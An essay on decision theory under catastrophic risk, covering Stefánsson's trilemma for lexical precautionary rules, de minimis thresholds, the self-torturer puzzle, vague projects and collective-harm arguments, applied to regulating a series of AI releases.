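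The model is partly a reply to Peterson and to Stefánsson's earlier theorems, which suggested that precaution could not be a coherent decision rule. It satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory, including transitivity, except continuity. Continuity implies that any outcome, however bad, can be acceptable to risk if the gamble's other prospects are good enough. In the model, this does not hold for catastrophes.

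*Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the model to dividing resources among several possible catastrophes. When the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can occur, the rule minimises the expected number of them. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) present a more general version that includes ordinary expected utility theory as a special case. They use it to examine ethical catastrophes, such as the discrimination that may result when health authorities bar men who have sex with men from giving blood as a precaution.

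Stefánsson reports that the model's defenders think probabilities and values are often too unclear for standard theory, and that a simple rule may then lead to better decisions than false precision. They also claim that the model describes how people actually reason about precaution. Their case does not depend on the claim that a catastrophe really is worse than any amount of ordinary harm. Stefánsson finds that claim very hard to believe, but he grants that the rule may work well in practice.

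### One more patient in intensive care

Even without a threshold for likelihood, the model needs a line between catastrophic outcomes and all others. Stewart remarks that anyone who can draw such a line must already be able to measure outcomes in a demanding sense. Stefánsson argues that wherever the harm comes in degrees, the line leads to one of three bad results: a trivial difference in harm greatly changes what one should do, the rule permits choices that go round in a circle, or the rule leaves no permissible option.

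He illustrates the trivial difference with a government deciding whether to lock down its economy early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose the government counts *x* more patients needing intensive care as a catastrophe, and its health experts agree that there would be at most *x* − 1 more without a lockdown. The economic gain from staying open seems to outweigh that harm. Then a fringe expert predicts exactly *x*. Everyone considers him the least reliable of the experts, but there is some chance that he is right. Under the lexical rule, no economic gain could now justify staying open.

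The verdict would make sense only if the difference between *x* − 1 and *x* patients were extremely important, but from society's point of view it is trivial. The philosopher Theron Pummer calls such a reaction hypersensitivity, because a slight difference in one respect makes a radical difference in another.

Stefánsson considers several defences. One is that the extra patient matters enormously because that patient turns a bad outcome into a catastrophe, but this requires explaining what is special about *x*. The best candidate is the number of beds. If a country can treat 5,000 patients, the 5,001st forces doctors to make a tragic choice about who goes without care. But only one person misses out, and each patient's chance of being that person is about 0.02 per cent on average. This hardly explains why a government may sometimes risk 5,000 patients but must never risk 5,001.

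Another reply is to count every death as a catastrophe, which Steel and Bartha suggest one might do in a case about choosing which patients to treat. Stefánsson accepts this from the viewpoint of a small hospital ward or a grieving family, but not for public policy. Letting the badness of the outcome grow smoothly and become infinite at *x* doesn't help either, because any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so the fringe expert's opinion would still decide the matter.

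The defender could instead make the line vague, so that one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. Stefánsson then imagines a long row of policies. Suppose policy 0 leads to at most 1,000 patients in intensive care, which is clearly not a catastrophe. Each later policy adds one patient and enough extra economic gain to make up for that patient, so the government should choose policy 1 over policy 0, policy 2 over policy 1, and so on. Policy 9,000 leads to 10,000 patients, which is clearly a catastrophe, so no gain can make it better than policy 0. The government's choices have gone round in a circle. (The self-torturer, a well-known puzzle about someone who accepts money for each tiny increase in pain, has a similar structure.)

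The circle would disappear if no number of patients counted as a catastrophe, but then the lexical rule would never restrain anything, and only ordinary cost-benefit analysis would remain.

A more careful defender could say that somewhere in the row it becomes indeterminate whether the extra gain justifies the extra patient, and that where this starts is also indeterminate. The defender would then have to say what a government may do when the verdict on two policies is indeterminate. If it may choose either, the rule still permits a circle. If it is indeterminate whether it may choose either, the government faces the same question again. If it may choose neither, and there are only two policies, it has no permissible option. Sunstein accuses strong precautionary principles of producing this paralysis, and Bartha and DesRoches had hoped to avoid it.

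Stefánsson also mentions the answer that the government must choose a particular one of the two options, but dismisses it as too implausible. That dismissal seems too quick, because choosing the safer option when the verdict is unclear is close to what many people want from a precautionary principle. But this policy only moves the problem to the point where the unclear cases begin. If that point is exact, a single patient makes an enormous difference there, and if it is vague, the government again needs to know what to do in the unclear cases around it.

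### A small chance of extinction

Human extinction is arguably different in kind from near-extinction, so a sharp line between them may be reasonable. A referee for Stefánsson's paper doubted even this, since extinction can be seen as the lowest point on a scale of how many people will ever live. But the probability of extinction comes in degrees, and Stefánsson shows that the same three results follow.

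Before the European research organisation CERN first ran its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics warned that the machine might create a black hole and end humanity. Some went to court, including the European Court of Human Rights, but the courts dismissed their claims. CERN's safety reviewers found no danger, reasoning that nature had already produced the same kind of collisions many times.

Stefánsson thinks they were right to do so, but he doubts that anyone could be entitled to complete certainty. He says people should have raised their estimate of the danger by a tiny amount in response to critics such as the biochemist Otto Rössler. Under the lexical rule, that would have been enough to cancel the experiment, however valuable the physics.

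The natural fix is to add a de minimis level, a probability below which the decision-maker may ignore a risk. Suppose the level is one in a billion and the judges put the chance of a black hole slightly below it. A second professor then agrees with Rössler, which raises their estimate slightly above that level. The rule now requires them to cancel an experiment it had permitted, although their estimate has barely changed.

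If the level is vague, the preferences become circular again. Stefánsson imagines that God offers a government a rise in national income in return for a chance of human extinction small enough to ignore. God then offers a larger rise for a very slightly larger chance, and keeps increasing both. Each offer looks better than the last, until the chance of extinction is clearly too large to ignore and the government should prefer no deal. A series of AI releases could follow the same pattern, with better products in place of the rise in income.

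Because every option carries some chance of extinction, a small chance can't by itself rule an option out. But the lexical rule still favours the option with the lowest chance, so even tiny differences between the options become decisive.

Stefánsson finds this version of the problem less troubling than the one about patients. He suspects that the model's defenders would accept that even a very small risk of extinction outweighs everything else. His examples also need unrealistic assumptions, such as exact predictions and a long series of finely graded options. The trilemma shows that a lexical rule cannot remove the problem of small steps without either a sharp line somewhere or some other way to settle unclear cases, but it does not show that officials who follow the rule will usually decide badly.

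### How small is small enough to ignore?

People ignore many small risks in ordinary life. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) examines, but does not endorse, the view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as the death of an innocent person. A strict lexical rule would forbid someone who holds this view from driving to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, because the drive has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone.

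In Smith's solution, the decision-maker first discards every outcome whose probability is below the de minimis level. They then rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1 and apply the lexical rule to the remaining outcomes. With a level of 1 in 5 million, the drive is permissible. Smith allows the level to vary with the moral stakes and with how much time and how many resources the decision-maker has.

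But the result can depend on how one counts outcomes. Suppose that one of 10 million identical-looking pills is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The chance of handing a friend the poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, which is below the level, so the decision-maker may ignore it. Now suppose that ten are poisoned. If "the friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its chance is 1 in a million and the decision-maker must take it into account. But if taking each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the decision-maker may ignore all ten.

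An AI developer could do the same with the ways a release might go wrong. Suppose the de minimis level is 1 per cent, and a system has a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through a cyberattack, 0.4 per cent through a biological weapon and 0.4 per cent by escaping human control. Each risk is below the level, but if no two can occur together, the total is 1.2 per cent. The regulator can prevent this by adding up the probabilities of all the routes to an equally bad outcome and comparing the total with the level. Smith proposes deciding which outcomes to ignore by how *abnormal* they would be instead of how improbable. Stefánsson objects that an earlier version of this idea also draws an exact line, so it does not escape his trilemma.

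A level of risk that is acceptable for a drive to the pharmacy may be far too high when the possible outcome is human extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price uses a rough comparison with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

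The aviation figure is for a single flight, and Price does not apply it to a single release. If a regulator did, a thousand releases at that level would carry a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000, so even a very low level does not limit the total risk unless someone also limits the number of releases. A low level also helps little if the risk estimates are wrong. Price recalls that NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic shuttle failure. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted after the *Challenger* explosion in 1986 put the risk at about 1 in 100.

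### Drawing a sharp line on purpose

A regulator can avoid the borderline cases by setting an exact limit below them. In the example where totals from 41 to 59 are borderline, the regulator could allow 40 releases, or 35 to leave room for errors. With a limit of 35, the claim that one more release never makes the difference is false for the thirty-sixth release, which breaks the rule. European Union law similarly uses the computing power used to train an AI model as a threshold for extra duties.

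The exact position of such a line is arbitrary, since there is no reason to choose 35 over 34 or 36, but there is still good reason to draw a line somewhere in that area. Most countries let people vote from the age of 18, although people don't suddenly gain political judgement on that birthday. Without a fixed age, officials would have to assess each young voter's maturity, which would lead to more mistakes and invite abuse.

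A limit whose exact value is arbitrary can still be unreasonably high or low. A limit of 35 releases is defensible only if there is reason to think that 35 are acceptable and that many more would not be.

The distinction between value and policy also partly weakens the trilemma. Stefánsson objects that a sharp line treats the difference between *x* − 1 and *x* patients as enormously important. A regulator can set a line without believing this. They can think that each patient, or each release, matters as much as the one before, and still expect a fixed limit to work better over a long series than judging each case afresh.

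Stefánsson would disagree that the limit changes which policy is better, because he thinks the ranking of public policies should depend on the policies themselves and not on what someone has chosen or promised. The regulator can accept this and still defend the limit as a way to act when the ranking is unclear.

An exact limit works badly for cases near it. Suppose the thirty-fifth release is a slightly better video editor, and the thirty-sixth is a medical system that would save 5,000 lives and add no more danger than the editor. A limit of 35 releases permits the video editor and blocks the medical system. A limit on total risk has the same problem. If the limit is 1 per cent, a total of 0.99 per cent passes and 1.01 per cent fails, although the difference is probably much smaller than the error in either estimate.

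Making an exception for a release that is barely over the limit restarts the sorites argument. If the thirty-sixth release may go ahead because it is so close to the thirty-fifth, the thirty-seventh may go ahead because it is so close to the thirty-sixth, and so on. An exception for very large benefits is safer, because a release can't qualify just by being close to an earlier one. Such exceptions still have to be rare, or the limit will stop having any effect.

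Setting the line low also has a drawback, because a regulator who stops at 35 gives up five releases that everyone agrees were acceptable. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good those releases would have been and how likely the regulator is to miscount. The regulator can make the change less abrupt by using several lines, for example by requiring outside tests from release 20 and an independent review from release 30 before the stop at 35. All three lines are exact, but less depends on where the first two are placed.

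### Who draws the line

The reasons for drawing a line don't determine exactly where it should go, so it matters who decides and how. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* that mathematics alone cannot determine what it means for an AI system to be safe. They connect three theories of vagueness with three approaches to AI safety and ethics.

Dobbe and colleagues link epistemicism with researchers who treat human preferences as a hidden fact that an AI system can learn by observing what people do. They object that this works badly when behaviour is hard to observe or when observing it would require surveillance. Ontic incomparabilism holds that there is no objective basis in the world for preferring one boundary to another. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with critics who think no single scheme can capture all human values and who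 reject some systems outright, such as facial recognition. They leave open whether refusal alone can lead to a fairer society.

The third theory, semantic indeterminism, holds that a word's meaning is only as definite as a community's agreement about it. The paper pairs it with work on measures of fairness between social groups, and objects that it leaves the difficult choices to designers. The paper's example is the European Commission's proposed AI law, which left companies some discretion over the precise technical means of meeting its requirements.

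These pairings are rather loose. Dobbe and colleagues suggest that, for an epistemicist, more information may help reveal the boundary, whereas Williamson and Sorensen think nobody could ever know it. Dobbe and colleagues also use "vagueness" to cover both disagreements about values and borderline cases, but two people could share all their values and still be unable to name the release at which the danger became serious.

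Their practical proposal does not depend on the pairings. They borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for a choice between options that differ greatly in kind, where neither is better but the choice may matter very much. They want developers to give people affected by a system a way to object at each stage, from deciding its purpose to overseeing its use. They also want developers to check both that the system meets its specification and that it behaves safely in its real setting, since it could do the first without the second. If disagreement persists, they want not building the system to remain an option.

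A regulator could choose a limit on AI releases in the same way, by consulting the people who would bear the risk as well as the companies that would profit. Consultation takes time, so the regulator must also decide what developers may do in the meantime. If developers are allowed to keep releasing systems, the total could pass through the borderline region before anyone has agreed on a limit.

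## One decision-maker who takes many attractive steps

A regulator who has drawn an exact line still has to keep to it, and the release just past the line will usually look worthwhile. Competition between companies makes keeping to the line harder, but it is hard even for one person who knows all the facts and has no rivals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a situation a "dynamic choice problem" when each of a person's choices seems to serve their concerns well but the series of choices serves them badly. A much-discussed example is the puzzle of the self-torturer, which the American philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990.

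### The self-torturer

The self-torturer wears a device that sends an electric current through her body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week she can leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one setting, and she receives $10,000 for each increase. She can never turn the dial down or take the device off.

Neighbouring settings feel the same to the self-torturer, but settings far apart do not, and the highest are agonising. She also knows what lies ahead. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell notes that she can compare the settings once a week.

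Each week, turning the dial earns her $10,000 and adds no pain that she can notice, so she seems to have a good reason to turn it. After a thousand weeks, or about 19 years, she has $10 million and is in agony, and she would gladly give back all the money to return to setting 0.

If ">" means "she prefers", and each setting comes with the money she has earned by then, her preferences are:

1 > 0, 2 > 1, 3 > 2, …, 1,000 > 999, and 0 > 1,000.

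These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. She also has no best option, because for every setting there is another she prefers. If she could buy her way back to 0 with everything she had earned, she would have the same reasons to start again. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, say that even someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational will find it hard to defend buying her way back and starting again.

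The self-torturer would never pick the last setting if she could choose once from the whole dial. She ends up there because she compares only two settings each week. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast her with an amnesiac who faces the same choices but forgets the earlier ones, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury, and expects no further offers. Although both end up in the same agony, the amnesiac seems reasonable each time he accepts, while the self-torturer seems unreasonable because she knows about the series.

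### Is every step worth taking?

Chappell thinks some of the steps must be bad deals. In a later post on Philosophy, et cetera (2016), he argues that if a hundred increases in pain together outweigh a hundred payments, then on average one increase outweighs one payment. The early steps may still be worthwhile, since the first payments probably matter most and the first increases in pain least. But the later steps can't all be worthwhile, so he sees no real puzzle.

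This argument treats the badness of a pain as the sum of the badness of its increases, so someone might object that an increase nobody can feel adds nothing. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy answered this objection in 1997 with a version in which the self-torturer first tries the settings in various orders and describes each one. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time, but use those descriptions 96 and 4 per cent of the time for the next setting. She then has evidence that the second setting hurts more, even though she can't feel the difference when she compares the two directly. If she cares about pain, she should weigh that difference against the money.

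Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that neighbouring settings can't all be alike in every respect, since setting 0 would then feel the same as setting 1,000. But they doubt that the statistics capture what the self-torturer cares about, which may be only how she feels now. They also note that the puzzle would arise even if she could feel each step. Many people would accept slightly worse pain for a large sum of money but wouldn't accept agony for any sum. Arntzenius and McCarthy expect extra money to be worth less to her as she gets richer, but the experimenters could offset that by raising the payments.

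Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) trace the mistake to a shortcut people use to compare similar options. When two options are nearly alike in one respect and clearly different in another, people tend to ignore the first respect and decide by the second. This works well enough for a single choice, but over a long series of choices the ignored differences add up.

Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible. People usually correct such errors once they see that their preferences are circular, but people who understand this puzzle still don't know which preference to change. They also argue that a preference between money and pain is not an estimate of some further fact, so the shortcut can't produce a wrong estimate. That reply is weaker for AI releases, because how much risk a release adds is a matter of fact, and a regulator who treats every small risk as zero is wrong about it.

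Their main objection concerns someone who faces only one of the steps. Barry has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at one of the settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will worsen it by an amount he can't detect, and he knows they won't ask again. Accepting seems reasonable, whatever the setting. But if the same step is a bad deal for the self-torturer, standard theory implies that it is also a bad deal for Barry, as long as they have the same wealth and preferences.

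Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore want any solution to require the self-torturer to stop before the end, but to allow her to accept any single offer in isolation. They call this condition non-segmentation. Chappell finds it strange, because the value of one more increase in pain should not depend on whether another offer follows.

### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn thought the self-torturer's preferences could be rational. He advised her to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. She could, for instance, compare only every fiftieth setting, where the differences are easy to feel, and choose the best of those.

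The standard theory of rational choice does not support Quinn's advice, as *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains. Suppose the self-torturer planned to stop at setting 50 and has now reached it. She prefers setting 51, which is still available, and the theory prohibits her from giving up something she prefers, all things considered. Quinn's advice therefore implies that a past decision can sometimes outweigh a present preference.

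In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants for the sake of argument that going up one setting always satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but he denies that she always ought to go up.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, argues that a person should stick to a plan she wants to change if she can reasonably expect to regret changing it and not to regret keeping it. Suppose the self-torturer planned to stop at setting 25. Bratman thinks she may reasonably expect that if she abandons that plan, she will go all the way to 1,000, since she would have little reason to keep to any later decision either.

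Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why she should expect this. The last setting is plainly unacceptable, so a rational person would stop somewhere before it. If she plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead, she has more money and her pain feels the same, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. They raise the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests choosing a safely acceptable setting at random and stopping there.

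### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution begins with what they call vague projects, which have no exact point of completion. Suppose someone is writing a book and wonders whether to read another newspaper article before going back to work. One more article would not prevent them from finishing the book in good time. The same is true of each later article, but a writer who always reads one more will never finish the book.

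They argue that such a project gives a person one requirement and many permissions. The writer must work on the book often enough over the whole period. Each permission allows the writer to work at a particular moment, even though reading would be more enjoyable and would do no harm. The writer can choose when to use these permissions, but must use enough of them to meet the requirement.

When a vague project involves writing, no single moment of writing is ever necessary. By contrast, someone who has to buy milk on the way home and has passed six of the seven shops on the route must stop at the seventh.

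The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living a life fairly free of pain. She may stop turning the dial for the sake of a fairly pain-free life, but she must not stop before she has made enough money. She is rational if she ends up with an acceptable combination of money and freedom from pain. Barry has no such permission to refuse his injection, because a single injection does not threaten a fairly pain-free life.

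In *Rational Powers in Action III*, on The Brains Blog, Tenenbaum concludes that someone can act rationally at every moment and still act irrationally over the whole period. If the self-torturer reaches setting 1,000, she has broken the requirement, but not at any particular setting. Tenenbaum also concludes that people with ends of this kind cannot maximise, so they have to settle for enough.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that standard theory can explain all this without special permissions. He begins with a shepherd who has ten hours until nightfall to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. The cairn is worth 200 units of utility and needs exactly 15 stones. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and the shepherd loses 4 units each time because he misses a television programme.

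The shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then start, which gives him 200 − 60, or 140 units. Until then, he can wait another half hour without losing anything, but if he waits another half hour after that, he loses the cairn. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when he has to start. But waiting is still not always best, so standard theory never implied that he should wait forever.

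Elson treats the self-torturer the same way. In his illustration, each setting brings money worth 5 units of utility and increases the disutility of the pain by about a third.

| Setting | Utility of the money | Disutility of the pain | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | about 4 | about 21 |
| 10 | 50 | about 17 | about 33 |
| 11 | 55 | about 23 | about 32 |
| 15 | 75 | about 73 | about 2 |
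| 16 | 80 | about 97 | about −17 |

She should stop at setting 10. The next turn still brings money, but it adds slightly more pain than the money is worth. A real person's preferences are less exact, so instead of one clearly best setting there is a range of borderline cases. Elson argues that she should stop somewhere in that range. If she stops outside it, she has definitely not done the best she could, but if she stops inside it, whether she has is indeterminate or unknowable.

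On this account the puzzle is a sorites argument that ends in an action. Tenenbaum and Raffman had rejected that reading because the self-torturer is deciding at each step whether a further increase in pain is worth the money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson answers that "worth the money" can have borderline cases just as "bearable" can. He admits he hasn't solved the version in which the steps are truly imperceptible, since it is hard to justify refusing money to avoid a difference that nobody could feel.

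Chappell also doubts that the projects are vague. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), he argues that a person's interest in avoiding pain comes in degrees, so less pain is simply better. He also finds it strange for a writer to aim at a vague level of "good enough".

Tenenbaum answers the general suspicion that the puzzle is a trick with vague words, though he doesn't name Elson. He says that repeated gambles produce a very similar structure. His paper with Raffman gives the example of a smoker for whom each cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same small, independent chance of causing a fatal cancer. If the smoker's preferences stay the same, then under standard theory smoking another cigarette is either always worthwhile or never worthwhile. Elson's solution needs a point at which the next step stops being worthwhile, and this case doesn't have one.

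Tenenbaum and Raffman think it can be perfectly rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit to avoid endangering one's life too much. Their view escapes the charge of playing with vague words. But a defender of standard theory can make the same objection to it as to counting past risks: if the first cigarette was worth smoking, so is the next.

### A single agent can ruin itself

In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005), the Canadian philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that environmental damage can flourish even without the conflict of interest often blamed for it, in which each polluter gains while others share the harm. When the effects of each act are negligible, preferences that are informed and understandable but not transitive can lead a single person or a fully united group to destruction.

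Imagine a town that owns a lake, has no neighbours, and agrees about everything. Each year it can let its factory discharge one more barrel of waste in return for a new playground or a cheaper bus service. One barrel never noticeably changes the water, so the townspeople accept the trade each year. Eventually the lake is dead, and they would give up all the playgrounds to restore it. They cannot solve this problem by negotiating with one another, because they never disagreed.

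University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies the puzzle to climate targets. There may be good reasons to set a target near a certain number, but they are seldom precise enough to rule out going slightly over it. The article also cites the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of driving for fun in a car that burns a lot of fuel, which brings some pleasure and, in normal circumstances, does no meaningful harm through its emissions.

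In her later work, Andreou argues that rational people can have cyclic preferences, and asks how they should choose. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, distinguishes ranking options against one another from sorting them into categories such as "terrible", "satisfactory" and "great". The self-torturer can still sort the settings into these categories without a cycle, even though her rankings are cyclic. Low settings may be satisfactory, since she is poor but comfortable, while middle settings may be great and high settings terrible.

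When there is no top-ranked option, Andreou says, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the best available category. This is stricter than Tenenbaum's "good enough". If setting 0 is satisfactory and setting 20 is great, stopping at 0 is a mistake. If all the options are bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable. The boundaries between categories may be vague, but the decision-maker can avoid borderline cases by stopping well inside the best category.

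Andreou also doubts that someone can act irrationally over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A person may be frittering away her life on a given afternoon, even if nothing she completes that afternoon ruins it, because what she is doing extends beyond that afternoon. In the same way, someone who has just turned on the oven to bake a cake is already baking it. The same could be true of the self-torturer while the pain is still mild, if she is on her way to agony and nothing in her habits or intentions will stop her.

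### One laboratory and its next release

Suppose that one laboratory, with no competitors, decides each month whether to release another AI system. Each release brings a real benefit, such as a better tool for diagnosing disease, and adds slightly to the danger. A release is often hard to reverse. The laboratory can switch off a system on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. If hospitals have reorganised their work around a system, withdrawing it also does harm.

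The analogy with the self-torturer is closest when risks continue for as long as systems remain in use. A laboratory with a hundred such systems running might well give up all the benefits to return to the start, as the self-torturer would. If each risk ends soon after release, a laboratory that has made a hundred lucky releases has nothing to undo. It may even take the outcome as proof that it was right. Its position is closer to the smoker's, because it accepts each gamble but would have refused the whole series at the start.

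The danger from AI also differs from pain because an extra 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe matters even if nobody can notice it. The argument that an unfelt increase doesn't count fails here, so Arntzenius and McCarthy's diagnosis fits a laboratory that ignores small risks better than it fits the original puzzle. But it does not help a laboratory that counts each risk correctly, finds each release worthwhile, and still thinks the total risk is too high.

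The self-torturer also has some warning, because she feels discomfort long before agony and can sample the worst settings before she commits herself. An AI laboratory can't sample a catastrophe first, and it may notice nothing wrong until one happens. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare knowing when to stop with taking a break from writing a memo to browse the web. People usually go back to work in time without deciding beforehand exactly when. But they need to be able to see how much time is left, so this skill is a poor model for releasing AI systems whose danger is hidden.

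Unlike the self-torturer, who already knows how every setting feels, a laboratory may learn from each release. It may find that a limit that looked sensible at the start is far too low or too high, so it has better grounds than she does for changing its plan.

The self-torturer also risks only her own comfort, so the acceptable stopping point depends on what she values. A laboratory imposes risk on other people who may value its products far less than it does. They may consider the combined result of its steps terrible even if the laboratory considers it great.

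A government is also less unified than the puzzle assumes, because officials change. A minister who approves one system without knowing about earlier approvals or expecting later ones is in the same position as the amnesiac. Each minister may act reasonably, yet their approvals may add up to a total that none of them would have chosen. If the government kept a record of past approvals and a forecast of future ones, ministers could at least no longer claim that they didn't know about the others.

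The dispute between Tenenbaum and Andreou affects how an outside auditor could respond. If the laboratory breaks its requirement only over the whole series, the auditor can never identify a single release as the wrong one. On Andreou's view, the auditor could object at any release that the laboratory is on a course it has no way to end, without having to show that this particular system was too dangerous.

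### Can a resolution to stop hold?

Suppose the laboratory resolves to make only ten releases and then finds that the eleventh looks as good as the tenth did. Tenenbaum and Raffman seem right that making one extra release and then stopping firmly need not be irrational, since the limit could just as well have been eleven.

Bratman's argument depends on what will actually happen next. He may be wrong about an ideally rational person, who can always stop later, but a laboratory's managers should ask what will be different when the twelfth release is ready. If their only reason to go past the tenth release is that the next one is useful and adds little risk, they will have the same reason at the twelfth and thirteenth. They should then expect to continue, and that expectation is a good reason to stop at the tenth.

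In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) discusses one approach to such cases, which is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. A plausible test is whether the laboratory already knew of its reason for continuing when it set the limit. It knew then that the eleventh release would be attractive, which is why it needed a limit. If it later discovered a safeguard that would halve the risk of each release, that would be a fair reason to reconsider.

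Small breaches can also add up. Tenenbaum imagines Larry, who spends $200 on a football and net to start a professional football career, then decides ten minutes later to be a stay-at-home father, for which he needs a $200 DVD. Tenenbaum thinks Larry is irrational only if repeated changes of mind leave him with too little money. Andreou objects that something has already gone wrong if the changes take him from a good financial position to a merely satisfactory one. By Andreou's reasoning, a laboratory that keeps relaxing its limit can fail by its own standards well before a disaster.

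A resolution alone leaves the next release as attractive as before. The laboratory can change that by agreeing in advance to pay a large penalty for exceeding the limit, or by giving an outside body the power to block releases. If the penalty is large enough, the eleventh release is no longer worth making. The outside body could still grant one small exception after another, but it has less reason to because it earns nothing from the releases.

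## Many contributors to one harm

When many developers share a market, each chooses only its own releases, whereas a laboratory with no rivals would choose them all. Each developer can say that the total danger would be much the same without its releases. Philosophers have studied this excuse since the 1970s, mostly through examples about food, pollution and voting.

### Beans and electric shocks

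The British philosopher Jonathan Glover gave a well-known early example in 1975, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. One hundred bandits raid a village where 100 people are having lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. A week later the bandits are hungry again but feel uneasy about stealing. Then they notice that each plate holds 100 beans, and that one bean gives too little pleasure for anyone to miss it. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any one of them.

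Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, gave a more disturbing version of the case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At first, each of 1,000 torturers has his own victim and turns a switch 1,000 times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but together they cause severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

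Nefsky (2015), in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, uses a simpler version with one victim and a dial with a thousand settings. Each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up one notch, perhaps in return for $50. Any of them could defend himself with what philosophers call the inefficacy argument:

1. If an act makes no outcome worse, its effects give nobody a reason to refrain from it.
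2. One turn of the dial makes no outcome worse.
3. So the effects of one turn give no torturer a reason to refrain.

All thousand torturers can use this argument, and the victim ends up in agony.

The argument is especially awkward for consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Kagan points out in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that people object to acts like these because of their results, so a theory that judges acts by their results ought to be able to condemn them. Most other moral theories face the problem too, since they count an act's effects among the reasons for or against it.

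### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan replies that the second premise is usually false. In what he calls triggering cases, most acts change nothing that matters, but one act changes a great deal. His example is a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. One extra fish usually makes no difference, because the remaining fish can replace it. But at some number, which nobody knows, the stock becomes too small to recover and collapses. (That number may depend on the weather or on luck, but this doesn't mean that there is no such number.)

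His argument about these cases goes as follows:

1. If few people act, the harm does not happen, and if enough people act, it does. So at some point one more act triggers it.
2. Nobody knows in advance which act that will be.
3. Each act therefore has a small chance of causing the whole harm.
4. If *n* people act and each is equally likely to be the one who triggers a harm of size *B*, the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*. This is the same as an equal share of the total.

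Suppose the acts also bring a total benefit of *g*, spread evenly among them. The expected value of one act is then *g*/*n* − *B*/*n*, which is negative whenever *B* is greater than *g*. So if the practice as a whole does more harm than good, each act in it has a negative expected value.

Kagan illustrates this with a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The first 24 sales have no effect on any chicken, but the twenty-fifth leads the butcher to order another crate. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered. The blog post *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) writes this as 1/*N* × *N*, where *N* is the number of chickens in a crate, so the crate size cancels out.

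The calculation depends on what the customer knows. A shop might place an order after every hundredth purchase, with each order causing 100 units of harm. Kagan imagines a light above the counter that is usually green but turns yellow when the next sale will trigger an order.

| What the customer knows about purchases since the last order | Chance of triggering an order | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
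| Nothing | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| There have been exactly 40 | 0 | 0 |
| There have been between 90 and 99, each equally likely | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| There have been exactly 99 | 1 | 100 |

A customer who knows nothing should not buy if the benefit is less than one unit. A regulator that charged for each act at its expected harm would also set the charge at one unit.

The butcher's orders repeat, so a customer who walks in at random is about as likely to be at one point in the cycle as at any other. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no such cycle. In the German paper *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?* ("Can Consequentialists Deal with Overdetermination?"), Mösenbacher calls the first kind of threshold periodic and the second singular. With a singular threshold, the chance that one contribution matters depends on how likely the total is to end up right beside the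 threshold. If experts were sure that a danger point lay either below 20 releases or above 200, and about 100 releases were on their way, one release more or less would almost certainly not matter.

### Harms with no trigger

The torturers do not seem to fit Kagan's argument. In his version, a thousand people each control one switch, and 778 of them have flipped theirs. The victim cannot tell the difference between 777 flipped switches and 778. If no flip can change how the victim feels, the expected harm of a flip is zero, and a payment of $50 makes it worthwhile.

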